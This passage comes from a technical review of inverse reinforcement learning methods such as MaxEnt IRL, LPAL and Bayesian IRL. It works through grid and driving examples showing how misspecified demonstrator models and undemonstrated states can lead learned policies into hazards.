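Brown and colleagues compared values of β in a small grid with one demonstration. With β = 10, one demonstrated action was a mistake under some of the plausible rewards, and a policy designed to be robust to uncertainty about the reward departed from the demonstration in one state. With a large β, that policy copied every demonstrated action.

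### When a mistake looks like a preference

Random errors average out over many demonstrations, but systematic errors do not. Suppose every coloured cell in the two-route example has a reward of −1, and the demonstrator wrongly believes the red cell is usually locked. With correct beliefs and β = 1, they would go through red 88 per cent of the time, because it saves two cells. With the false belief, they go through white 90 per cent of the time. MaxEnt IRL then fits a reward difference of 2.20 in favour of white, when the true difference is 2 in favour of red, and more demonstrations would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

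A habit has the same effect, because the data would be identical if the demonstrator had started going through white years ago, when the red cell really was locked, and never reconsidered. The error also carries over when someone uses the reward elsewhere, since an agent with weights (0, −2.20) avoids red cells everywhere, including ones the demonstrator knows are open.

The false belief violates an assumption about what the demonstrator knows. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), methods in this tradition assume that the policy is optimal, apart from decision noise, for the true dynamics of the task. So the demonstrator must know those dynamics as well as the learner does.

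People depart from the model in many other ways. Skalse and Abate mention evidence that people are often sensitive to risk and that they discount hyperbolically, which makes them impatient about short delays and comparatively patient about long ones. Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning for each of these biases, but the analyst has to know which one to include.

Evidence from human data is mixed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that noisy rationality explains human behaviour comparatively well on various data sets. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* cites a 2019 finding that agents trained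 without regard to human biases perform poorly with people, especially on cooperative tasks. These results don't show how far a typical learned reward is from what the person wanted, since nobody can observe the true reward directly.

### How much error the inferred reward tolerates

Even if every model of people is somewhat wrong, a small mistake in the model might cause only a small mistake in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate worked out when this holds for a learner with unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The learner assumes one rule for turning rewards into behaviour, while the demonstrator follows another. The learner then finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, to rank all policies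 in the same order.

| Assumed model | Departures that keep the same optimal policies | Departures that keep the same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Action-based Boltzmann | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong β only |

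A wrong β is harmless in this analysis because it only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number. If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the demonstrator can depart much further from the action-based model. The demonstrator could make serious errors as often as minor ones, provided that the best action in each state remained the most common.

MaxEnt IRL lacks this tolerance, as the three routes show. If routes 1 and 2 are better than route 3 by 0.3 and the demonstrator follows the action-based model, the demonstrator takes the better road at A more often. But 43 per cent of trips use route 3 and 29 per cent use each of the others, so MaxEnt IRL assigns route 3 a reward 0.39 higher than theirs. A planner using that reward always takes route 3, the worst route.

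Exact agreement is a demanding standard, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error instead. They used a distance between rewards that ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. For a class that includes both random models in the table, limiting the difference between the observed and predicted policies, however tightly, still does not guarantee a distance below 1.

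This is because opposite rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. A demonstrator who prefers white by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who prefers red by 0.01 takes white 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point turns one into the other. This is a worst case, though. If the true share is 90 per cent and the learner observes 89, the fitted reward difference falls only from 2.20 to 2.09. Skalse and Abate's distance also ignores the scale of the rewards, so reversing a preference of 0.01 counts as much as reversing one of 100. The reversal does little harm if the demonstrator was nearly indifferent, but a lot if they cared strongly and were very unreliable.

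#### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of at least 0.5. Suppose the demonstrator in the switch example follows the indoor reward with a discount factor of 0.5, but the learner assumes 0.51. A reward of 100 per step indoors, with a penalty of 50.5 for pressing the right switch, then fits the behaviour perfectly. With the learner's discount factor, the next step's reward is worth 0.51 × 100 = 51, and subtracting the penalty leaves the required advantage of 0.5. With the true discount factor, that reward is worth only 50, which is less than the penalty, so an agent that plans with this reward presses left.

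The same thing happens with transition probabilities if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. A gamble that pays 900 for success and −100 for failure has an expected value of 0 if it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and of 10 if it succeeds 11 per cent of the time.

Both examples rely on large rewards that almost cancel, and a short list of features can rule such rewards out. If the only feature records whether the agent is indoors, the learner with the wrong discount factor fits a weight of 0.98 instead of 1, and its plan is still correct. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may remove some of their negative results, as long as the restricted class still contains the true reward. The theorems are therefore much more worrying when the reward is a flexible function, such as a neural network, than when it depends on a few well-chosen features.

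Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in 2021 and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduces them.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone isn't enough for a learner to infer a person's biases and reward together. If it were, there would be no need to build each bias into the model by hand. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce that same policy.

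Suppose a person always goes through white. At least three strange descriptions fit perfectly:

- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they in fact do.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever they in fact do.
- The person goes through white whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.

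Observing the demonstrator in a second environment can resolve the ordinary ambiguity in a reward, but it can't distinguish a person who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative, because the two act identically in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that if a learner assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, some reward consistent with the data makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

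Preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three strange descriptions need little more than the policy and a few instructions, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs in any description adds very little to the program's length, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.

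A sensible description should be more complex because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they state its conclusion as a conjecture. The formal results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible description is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations like finding a maximum or reversing a sign.

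They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as approximately rational, which nobody can deduce from observations alone. People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is a strong assumption of this kind. It fixes the planner, which rules out the strange descriptions but also rules out every systematic bias.

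Other researchers have tried less rigid assumptions. In 2019, Shah and colleagues learned the planner from data. An early version of their method started from noisy rationality and then adapted to a biased agent, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a promising first try. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties. Another approach treats biases as the best use of limited time and computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to carry out, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

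*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a smaller change: lowering β wherever a cognitive bias is likely to distort a person's judgement, so that the learner gives that judgement less weight. The paper applies this to people's comparisons of language-model outputs and says it could extend to demonstrations. For the driver with a false belief about a locked road, the learner would discount the choices at that junction. Someone still has to know where the biases are, so the proposal adds a normative assumption.

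MaxEnt IRL is still usable. A taxi driver who knows the city well probably chooses routes roughly as the model assumes, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems. But a good fit to the demonstrations is not evidence that the learner has separated the driver's preferences from their mistakes.

### What LPAL needs instead

LPAL avoids this problem because it doesn't infer what the demonstrator wanted. In the example of the supposedly locked cell, it draws no conclusion about red cells, but it does repeat the demonstrator's error. With both colours marked as bad, the learner goes through white nine times in ten and earns −2.8 per trip, like the demonstrator, when it could have earned −1.

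In exchange, LPAL needs accurate feature counts, and the true reward has to be a weighted sum of the basis rewards with every sign correct. When these conditions fail, LPAL can do much worse than the expert. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Boularias and Chaib-Draa used grids like those of the 2008 speed tests, but estimated the counts from ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. On a 16 by 16 grid with 16 regions, the expert earned 0.47 per step and LPAL earned 0.04. Over six combinations of grid size and number of regions, LPAL earned between 3 and 14 per cent of the expert's reward. Copying the expert's action from the nearest demonstrated state did about as well as the expert in most cases, because neighbouring cells on an open grid often have the same best action.

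LPAL did badly partly because the sample was small and partly because of the length of the demonstrations. The estimated counts stopped after 50 steps, while LPAL computes the learner's own counts over an infinite future, so the two were not comparable. Maximum margin planning did just as badly with the same estimates, and Boularias and Chaib-Draa expected any method that relied on those estimates to fail in the same way. MaxEnt IRL also has to match estimated counts, so it could fail this way too.

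They then replaced each estimate with the highest count that any policy could achieve while agreeing with the expert in every demonstrated state. This raised LPAL's reward on five of the six grids. The reward rose to 0.16 in the case above and to 0.44 in the best case, where the expert earned 0.59.

LPAL failed differently on two simulated racetracks, where it did badly whichever way the researchers calculated the expert's counts. Poor estimates can't be the whole explanation, because on the first track the car always started in the same place, the demonstrations covered most of the states it could reach, and maximum margin planning did well with the ordinary estimates. Boularias and Chaib-Draa attribute this to LPAL trying to increase the frequency of features that do not necessarily bring a high reward, such as hitting obstacles. LPAL treats every feature it receives as good, so the designer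 has to enter obstacles with a negative sign.

### Three bad drivers

Even with the right features and signs, LPAL may gain little from a poor demonstrator. Syed and colleagues tested this in a simulator of a busy three-lane highway, where the driver could move left or right, speed up or slow down. The three basis rewards were:

- speed, worth 1/2, 3/4 or 1 at the three possible speeds
- collisions, worth 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise
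- off-road, worth 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible totals were 10 for speed and 5 for each of the others.

The three experts were each designed to be optimal for one basis reward and mediocre for the other two. The "fast" expert drove fast but had 1.1 collisions and 10 off-road events per second. The "avoid" expert never hit another car, but it drove slowly and went off the road as often as the "fast" expert. The "road" expert stayed on the road, but it drove slowly and had 1.1 collisions per second.

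The researchers ran both LPAL and MWAL, the older method that solves the same game in rounds, for each expert. They scored the learned policies first with all the weight on the expert's speciality, then with random weights, averaging the scores over 10,000 draws.

| Expert | True weights | Expert's return | MWAL | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | All on speed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | Random | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
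| Avoid | All on collisions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Avoid | Random | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Road | All on off-road | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Road | Random | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

When the expert was optimal for the true reward, LPAL and MWAL both matched it exactly. With random weights, both beat the expert, but LPAL's improvement was only 28 to 39 per cent of MWAL's. A method that only matched feature counts, like MaxEnt IRL, would have equalled the expert's return in every row.

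The random-weight scores are consistent with drawing each weight separately between 0 and 1, in which case a perfect driver would average 10. If the weights in each draw had added up to 1, as LPAL assumes, no policy could have averaged more than 6.67. Returns are linear in the weights, so this difference in scale does not affect the comparison between the methods.

Syed and colleagues blamed LPAL's weaker results on how poorly it handles ties among policies better than the expert's. No policy can beat the "fast" expert on speed, so the smallest gap cannot exceed zero. Copying the expert makes all three gaps zero. Driving equally fast without hitting anything or touching the grass makes the speed gap zero and the other two positive. The smallest gap is zero in both cases, so the solver may return either policy or, as interior-point solvers usually do, something in between, which would fit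 LPAL's partial improvement.

MWAL has the same theoretical guarantee, and Syed and colleagues wondered whether a stronger one might be provable. Its results are probably better because it starts with equal weights on all features and never reduces any to zero. Every policy it computes is therefore optimal for a reward that includes at least a small benefit for avoiding collisions and grass, so the policy avoids them when doing so doesn't reduce speed.

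A second linear programme could give LPAL the same advantage by holding the smallest gap at its best value and maximising the sum of all the gaps. The stricter rule in Syed's thesis, which then raises the next smallest gap, would also break these ties. The 2008 paper instead recommends LPAL for problems with many states or features, and a version of MWAL when the demonstrator may be far from optimal.

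## When do the methods fail to separate safe from unsafe behaviour in states never demonstrated?

Both methods fail when the choice in an unseen state depends on a trade-off between features that the demonstrations did not settle. MaxEnt IRL still returns a definite probability there, but it comes from the optimiser's starting point or from a limit on the weights. LPAL returns no action for a state that its policy never reaches. If some of the learner's trips start in an unseen state, LPAL's policy may enter a hazard just to balance its feature counts.

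### The choice at start B

Suppose the two-route example has a second start, B, from which the agent can reach an exit through six white cells or one red cell. All ten demonstrations began at A, where the choice was between three white cells and one red cell. If the red cell is a hazard, a safe learner should take the white route from B, even though it is twice as long as the white route from A.

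MaxEnt IRL computes a policy for B from the weights it fitted at A. The fit requires only that 3θ_white − θ_red = ln 9. The log odds of the white route at B are therefore

6θ_white − θ_red = ln 9 + 3θ_white,

which depends on θ_white, and the demonstrations do not determine θ_white.

| θ_white | θ_red | Probability of white at A | Probability of white at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
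| 0 | −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| −0.73 | −4.39 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −8.20 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The weights in the last row penalise red cells, but they penalise white cells too. Six white cells have a total reward of −12, which is worse than −8.20 for one red cell, so an agent that planned optimally for these weights would always go through red from B.

Gradient ascent from zero gives the weights in the first row. They produce the reassuring-looking figure of 0.98 by rewarding white cells, though the demonstrator may only have been avoiding red. The difference matters when the agent starts where it can leave through either an uncoloured corridor or a path with four white cells and one red one. It takes the path with the red cell 92 per cent of the time under the first row's weights, because they reward the white cells along the way, and 10 per cent of the time under the second row's.

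Other methods pick one reward from many in the same way. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that many algorithms output only one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, which may not be the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that a linear-programming solver may return a degenerate reward that is the same everywhere.

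### Which choices the demonstrations settle

Whether the demonstrations settle a new choice depends on the features of the paths. When moves always succeed, the MaxEnt model gives two paths ζ and ζ′ from the same start the log odds

ln [P(ζ)/P(ζ′)] = θ·(f(ζ) − f(ζ′)),

because the partition function cancels. If the demonstrator follows the model, unlimited demonstrations from a start reveal these log odds for every pair of paths available there. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the feature differences between those pairs, taken over all demonstrated starts. The learner then knows each θ·dᵢ.

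Now take two paths from a new start with feature difference v. If v is a weighted sum of the known differences, v = c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ, then

θ·v = c₁(θ·d₁) + … + cₙ(θ·dₙ),

and the learner knows everything on the right. The set of all such weighted sums is the span of the known differences.

The demonstrations fix the odds between two paths from a new start only if the paths' feature difference, v, lies in the span of the differences dᵢ between paths available at demonstrated starts. If v lies outside that span, it has a non-zero part u that is perpendicular to every dᵢ. Adding tu to the weights, for any number t, leaves the log odds at the demonstrated starts unchanged, so the new weights fit the demonstrations just as well. But it changes the log odds at the new start by t|u|². Weights that fit the demonstrations can therefore make the probability of choosing one path over the other any value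 strictly between 0 and 1.

In the two-route example, the only known difference is (3, −1), and the difference at B is (6, −1). This splits into

(6, −1) = 1.9 × (3, −1) + (0.3, 0.9).

The demonstrations determine the first part, which contributes 1.9 × ln 9, or 4.17, to the log odds, but give no information about the second. Gradient ascent from zero never moves in the direction (0.3, 0.9), so the second part contributes nothing, and log odds of 4.17 give the probability of 0.98.

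To apply the criterion, an engineer can write the known differences as the rows of a matrix, add v as another row, and check whether the rank rises. If it does, the known differences do not determine the choice. When actions have random outcomes, the same test works for the causal version of MaxEnt IRL, with policies replacing paths and their feature counts replacing path totals. Rolland and colleagues give a similar rank test for using a reward of unrestricted form in a new environment.

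With one feature per cell, the criterion barely constrains behaviour in cells that cannot be reached from the demonstrated starts. No path from A passes through the cells next to B, so every known difference is zero in those features. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, averaged the rewards consistent with a deterministic demonstrator, using a set of rewards that favours no policy in advance. In visited states, the average reward is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others. In unvisited states, their algorithm gives every action the same reward. Shared features let a method distinguish between actions in such states, but only by assuming that a red cell near B is worth the same as a red cell near A.

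The criterion also assumes that the demonstrator sometimes deviates, because the strength of a preference is inferred from deviations. If the demonstrator always picks the best path, the demonstrations provide only inequalities. For example, ten white journeys out of ten at A show only that w·(3, −1) ≥ 0. Such inequalities determine which of two paths from a new start is at least as good only if the difference between the paths is a nonnegative combination of known differences, or the negative of one. The difference at B is neither, so consistent demonstrations at A do not determine the choice at B either.

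### What LPAL does at start B

LPAL computes its policy by dividing each action's occupancy in a state by the state's total occupancy. If every trip starts at A, the learner never reaches B, so the ratio there is 0/0. LPAL's guarantee still holds, because behaviour at B has no effect on the return from A. But if someone later puts the agent at B, the software may choose uniformly, take the first action on its list, or stop with an error. It is more dangerous if the solver leaves tiny rounding errors in place of the zeros, because dividing one by another can produce a policy that strongly favours an arbitrary action.

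Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, avoid the division by zero by assuming that every state has some chance of being the start. This makes the policy well defined, but the target counts may then come from a different set of starts. Suppose half the learner's trips start at B, and the target counts still come from the ten demonstrations at A. Both colours have a basis reward of −1, and the learner takes white with probability p at A and q at B. The gaps are

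- white: 2.7 − 1.5p − 3q
- red: 0.5p + 0.5q − 0.9.

Avoiding red takes three extra white cells from A but six from B, so LPAL first raises p to 1. It then raises q until the two gaps are equal, at q = 0.457. It therefore crosses red on about 54 per cent of trips from B, although no demonstration shows that this is acceptable. Because v* is −0.17, LPAL can do worse than the demonstrator and still meet its guarantee. If only the red cell matters, it does worse by the full 0.17, crossing red on 27 per cent of all trips instead of 10 per cent.

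The result is even more surprising when few trips start at B.

| Share of trips starting at B | Red from A | Red from B | v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 25% | 0% | 66% | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0% | 54% | −0.17 |
| 100% | undefined | 49% | −0.39 |

The demonstrator crosses red on one journey in ten, so LPAL can cross red equally often without doing worse than the demonstrator on the red feature. It crosses at B, where crossing saves the most white cells. In the first two rows, the learner matches the demonstrator's counts exactly and v* is zero, yet the learner always goes through red from B. A user who checked only the sign of v* would not detect this.

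MaxEnt IRL avoids this error if it compares each demonstration with paths from the same start. If someone instead computes its expected counts with half the trips starting at B, no policy can reach the target of (2.7, 0.1). The likelihood then has no maximum, and the weights grow without limit.

LPAL can fail even when every state has been demonstrated, if the mix of starting states in the demonstrations differs from the mix in the learner's own trips. Suppose the demonstrator always takes white from both A and B, and the learner records equally many trips from each. The demonstrations then average 4.5 white cells and no red ones per trip, and LPAL tries to match those counts. If 90 per cent of the learner's own trips start at B, always taking white would use an average of 5.7 white cells, well above the target. LPAL reduces this by going through red on 19 per cent of trips from B, although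 every demonstration from B went through white. Copying the demonstrated actions would have reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Doko and colleagues prove with a two-state example that LPAL can miss the expert's policy even when the data contain the expert's action in every state.

### Other ways to miss a hazard

#### The hazard's feature never appeared

Suppose black cells exist near some new start, but no path from A contains one. The demonstrated count of black cells is then zero, and so is the model's expected count, whatever the weights. The gradient for the weight on black is therefore always zero, and the weight keeps its initial value. If that value was zero, MaxEnt IRL treats a black cell like an uncoloured one. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that detects a novel object in the road.

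Demonstrations can provide evidence about a hazard that the demonstrator could have entered but always avoided. Red was available from A, so choosing white on all ten journeys is evidence about the choice between white and red. There is no such evidence for black cells, because the demonstrator never had the chance to avoid one.

LPAL is more cautious if the designer lists black as a feature. Suppose half the trips start where the choice is between three white cells and one black cell, and all three colours have a basis reward of −1. The demonstrator's count for black is zero, so any use of black makes the gap for black negative. Both LPAL and the version for unknown signs therefore never enter a black cell, but they go through red on 20 per cent of trips from A to compensate for the extra white cells. The demonstrations contain no evidence that black is dangerous, and the version for unknown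 signs would also avoid a free lift to the exit.

If the designer does not list black, this caution disappears. The black cell then looks like an uncoloured cell, so crossing it appears to carry no penalty. In the same problem, LPAL takes the black route on at least 27 per cent of trips from the new start, and possibly on all of them, depending on how the solver breaks ties.

#### Safe and unsafe states have the same features

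Suppose the second white corridor beside A is thin ice, and every demonstrator who chose white used the solid corridor. Both corridors have feature totals of (3, 0), so MaxEnt IRL gives each a probability of 0.45 and crosses the ice on nearly half its trips. For LPAL, any split of the 0.9 probability between them is optimal.

The span criterion does not detect the problem here. The difference between the corridors is (0, 0), which lies in every span, so the model's prediction of even odds is unique. The criterion tests whether the demonstrations determine the model's prediction, not whether the features are adequate. LPAL, as Syed and colleagues define it, has the same limitation because it assumes that two state-action pairs with equal basis rewards have equal true rewards. More demonstrations would not help, because averaging the features discards the only evidence about the ice.

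#### The environment has changed

An agent can face an unfamiliar choice in a familiar state. If building work lengthens the white corridor at A from three cells to six, the agent at A faces the choice that previously existed only at B. The fitted MaxEnt weights again allow any probability of going through red. When LPAL is solved again with the new map and the old target counts, its policy goes through red on 49 per cent of trips.

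Keeping the old policy would be safer in this case, since it still takes white nine times in ten. But the old policy does not protect against an action that leads to a new state. Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, warn that standard imitation methods assume fixed dynamics and that their performance can degrade severely when the dynamics shift.

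Averaging over all consistent rewards doesn't remove this difficulty. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli used a demonstrator who moved right for a few steps on a 10 by 10 grid and then stopped. They reversed the arrow actions in a second grid, so that pressing right moved the agent left. An agent following the policy for the average reward still tried to repeat the demonstrated button presses. As with the swapped switches, the demonstrations fit a preference for the destination and a preference for the button equally well.

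#### The hazard is subject to a limit

Some safety rules limit how often an agent may do something. Suppose a rule allows the red cell on at most 60 per cent of trips from A, and a demonstrator in a hurry uses it exactly that often. MaxEnt IRL fits a reward that is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher for the red route. Its stochastic policy takes the red route on 60 per cent of trips and obeys the rule, but an agent that plans optimally for the fitted reward always takes the red route and breaks the rule.

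*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some problems with constraints, any reward that an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm returns has at least one unsafe optimal policy. This is because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while the best policy under a constraint may have to be random.

They also show that a single learned penalty may not be able to represent a limit that several demonstrators share. Suppose one demonstrator values the red short cut at 2 and another at 5, and the rule limits both to using it on 60 per cent of trips. With a penalty instead of the rule, mixing the routes is optimal only if the routes are equally good, which would require a penalty of 2 for the first demonstrator and 5 for the second.

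### When unseen states cause no trouble

MaxEnt IRL can predict behaviour at a new start if the start offers a trade-off that the demonstrations already cover. If the agent can cross either six white cells or two red ones, the difference is (6, −2), which is twice the known difference of (3, −1). The log odds are therefore 2 ln 9, and the white route has probability 0.988 under every pair of weights that fits A. If another new start offers a choice between five white cells and two white cells plus one red, the difference is (3, −1) again, so the all-white route has probability 0.90.

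Estimation errors at A still affect predictions for other starts. If the demonstrator's true share of white journeys at A were 80 per cent instead of 90, the probability at the start with two red cells would be 0.94 instead of 0.988. More demonstrations at A would correct this error, but no number of them would settle the choice at B.

A method can predict behaviour well without recovering the true reward. Ziebart and colleagues' model predicted routes on withheld Pittsburgh taxi trips better than the alternatives, even though redundant road features left its weights partly undetermined. Fewer than two thousand training trips were enough to learn how drivers traded one kind of road against another. But the test measured agreement with ordinary routes, not behaviour around rare hazards.

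In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, the behaviour of two firms, whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward. Yet every reward consistent with both firms correctly predicted the behaviour of a third firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. The predictions held despite the much larger shocks because the third firm's behaviour did not depend on the part of the reward that remained unknown.

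They also prove that two demonstrators with different discount factors in the same environment can be enough to predict how a third would behave with any other discount factor. This works whenever at least one action can be swapped in order with every other action without changing the probabilities of where the agent ends up. Moves on an open grid meet this condition except at the edges, and the prediction still succeeded on their grid.

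LPAL's guarantee covers a new start if the target counts include the demonstrator's journeys from that start in the right proportion, because v* is then never negative. LPAL can also succeed at B without such journeys if the signs of the features are enough to determine the right choice. For example, if the designer declares white good and red bad, and half the trips start at B, LPAL always takes white from both starts and v* is 0.1.

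Missing data about a state need not matter if the data show where the demonstrator went next. Doko and colleagues describe a start state with two actions, one leading to a rewarding state and the other to a harmful one. The data contain only visits to the rewarding state. LPAL can still recover the right first action because only that action produces those visits. LPAL cannot infer the right action at B this way, because the visit counts came from trips that began elsewhere.

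### Tests on grids and in a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues built a small grid to examine this problem. Its cells are red or white, and both colours have unknown costs. The agent moves in four directions without errors, the exit is in the bottom right corner, and the discount factor is 0.95. The learner sees one demonstration, which reaches the exit through white cells only. The demonstration includes no actions for the cells at the top right, where the shortest path to the exit goes through red.

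The demonstration suggests that the demonstrator prefers white to red and wants to leave, but it doesn't show how bad red is. MaxEnt IRL produced a very random policy that sometimes took shortcuts through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL always avoided red, but its policy was also very random and did not always leave quickly.

LPAL is cautious here but not at B. The choice of version does not explain the difference, because Brown and colleagues used the version for unknown signs, which also takes red on 54 per cent of trips from B when half the trips start there. A demonstration without red cells is not enough to make LPAL avoid red either. If all ten demonstrated journeys at A had been white, and half the trips again started at B, the same version would still take red on 43 per cent of trips from B, because always taking white would use more white cells than the target.

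The likely explanation is that the grid lets the learner match both counts without entering red. The agent can step back and forth between white cells until its white count reaches the target. The two-route example doesn't allow this, and its white route from B is too long rather than too short. In the grid, leaving early would make the white count too low, which this version of LPAL treats as an error, so staying longer on white cells reduces the error. The original version, with both colours marked bad, could also stay longer than necessary, because all policies that avoid red and stay within the white target tie for the best smallest gap.

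Brown and colleagues do not state the start distribution, which matters because LPAL's actions in the top right cells are meaningful only if some trips start there or wander there. If LPAL's trips start in more places than the demonstration did, the target counts are also wrong, as in the example with B.

The MaxEnt baseline also differs from the 2008 method. Brown and colleagues multiplied rewards by β = 10 and fixed the length of the weight vector at 1. With the length fixed, the search can stop while the policy's feature counts still differ from the demonstrator's, provided the difference points in the same direction as the weights. With only one feature, the weight has to be 1 or −1, so a choice that depends on a single cell would have a probability of 0.99995 or 0.00005, however often the demonstrator made that choice. The policy they tested therefore need not match feature counts, although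 they describe MaxEnt IRL as doing so.

Fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't settle the choice at B either. In the two-route example with β = 10, two weight vectors of length 1 exactly match the demonstrated rate of nine white journeys in ten. The policy takes white from B more than 99.99 per cent of the time with weights of about (0.38, 0.92), but only 0.5 per cent of the time with weights of about (−0.25, −0.97).

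The scores in the study are weaker evidence than the policies. The grid has no true reward, so Brown and colleagues scored each policy on 2,000 rewards sampled from a posterior, a distribution over rewards that are plausible given the demonstration. Their method chose its policies by optimising the average and worst-case returns on that same sample, so no other policy could have beaten it on both. The comparison shows how far the two older methods fell short by this standard, but not whether a different standard would favour them. Crossing red was not necessarily a mistake, since their method also crossed a red cell in one setting.

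Doko and colleagues tested the version of LPAL for unknown signs on a 40 by 40 grid of coloured cells, with up to 10,000 demonstrated state-action pairs. LPAL performed very well when the states came from the expert's own journeys. In a second test, the states came from an agent moving at random, and the expert supplied the right action in each. LPAL then did poorly, and more data did not reliably improve it. GAIL, which also matches occupancies, had the same problem. The expert's actions were correct in both tests, so the failure came from treating the random agent's visits as the expert's.

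Lindner and colleagues used MaxEnt IRL to learn safety limits from demonstrators with different goals. Their 10 by 10 grids had 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They tried three ways of turning the fitted rewards into a penalty, which they added to the reward for a new task. Across 100 random trials, none of the three produced safe policies, whether the task and environment stayed the same, the goals changed, or moves that had been random during training became reliable. The policies came closest to safety in the first case, but they still broke the limits often.

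In a simulated road intersection, crashes also lowered the reward, and the MaxEnt policies usually avoided them. But the policies did not keep to speed limits or safe distances where these conflicted with the task. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers learned from left and right turns and then rewarded driving straight on. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the learned penalty was no longer the right size. In the two-route example, a penalty of 2.20 on red keeps a MaxEnt agent on the white route 90 per cent of the time if white is neutral. If a new task gives a reward of 5 for going through the red cell, the same agent does so 94 per cent of the time.

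Not all of these failures are failures of generalisation. The MaxEnt policies were unsafe even without transfer, because the demonstrators obeyed limits that an ordinary reward may be unable to express. The same baselines gave similar results when a margin-based method replaced MaxEnt IRL, so the entropy term was probably not the cause. The additional violations on the new driving task are better evidence of a generalisation problem, although that experiment used only five random trials per setting.

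## What additional information or objective makes the choice in unseen states safer?

New data or a safety constraint can settle a choice that the demonstrations left open. A distribution over rewards or a worst-case objective can't settle it, but either can make the learner act more cautiously while the choice remains open. A cautious learner may still enter the hazard. At start B, for example, a learner that plans for the worst plausible reward may go straight through the red cell.

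### A distribution over rewards

MaxEnt IRL returns one reward out of the many that fit. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for each of them. It combines a prior P(R), which describes how plausible each reward was before the demonstrations, with the likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b))].

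The product is over the demonstrated state-action pairs, and the sum is over the actions b available in state s. This likelihood is the action-based Boltzmann model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

The posterior usually has no simple formula, so programs draw samples from it. Brown and colleagues repeatedly made a small random change to the weights, solved the MDP for the new weights, and accepted or rejected the change according to how well the new weights explained the demonstrations. Solving an MDP for every proposed change takes up most of the method's computation.

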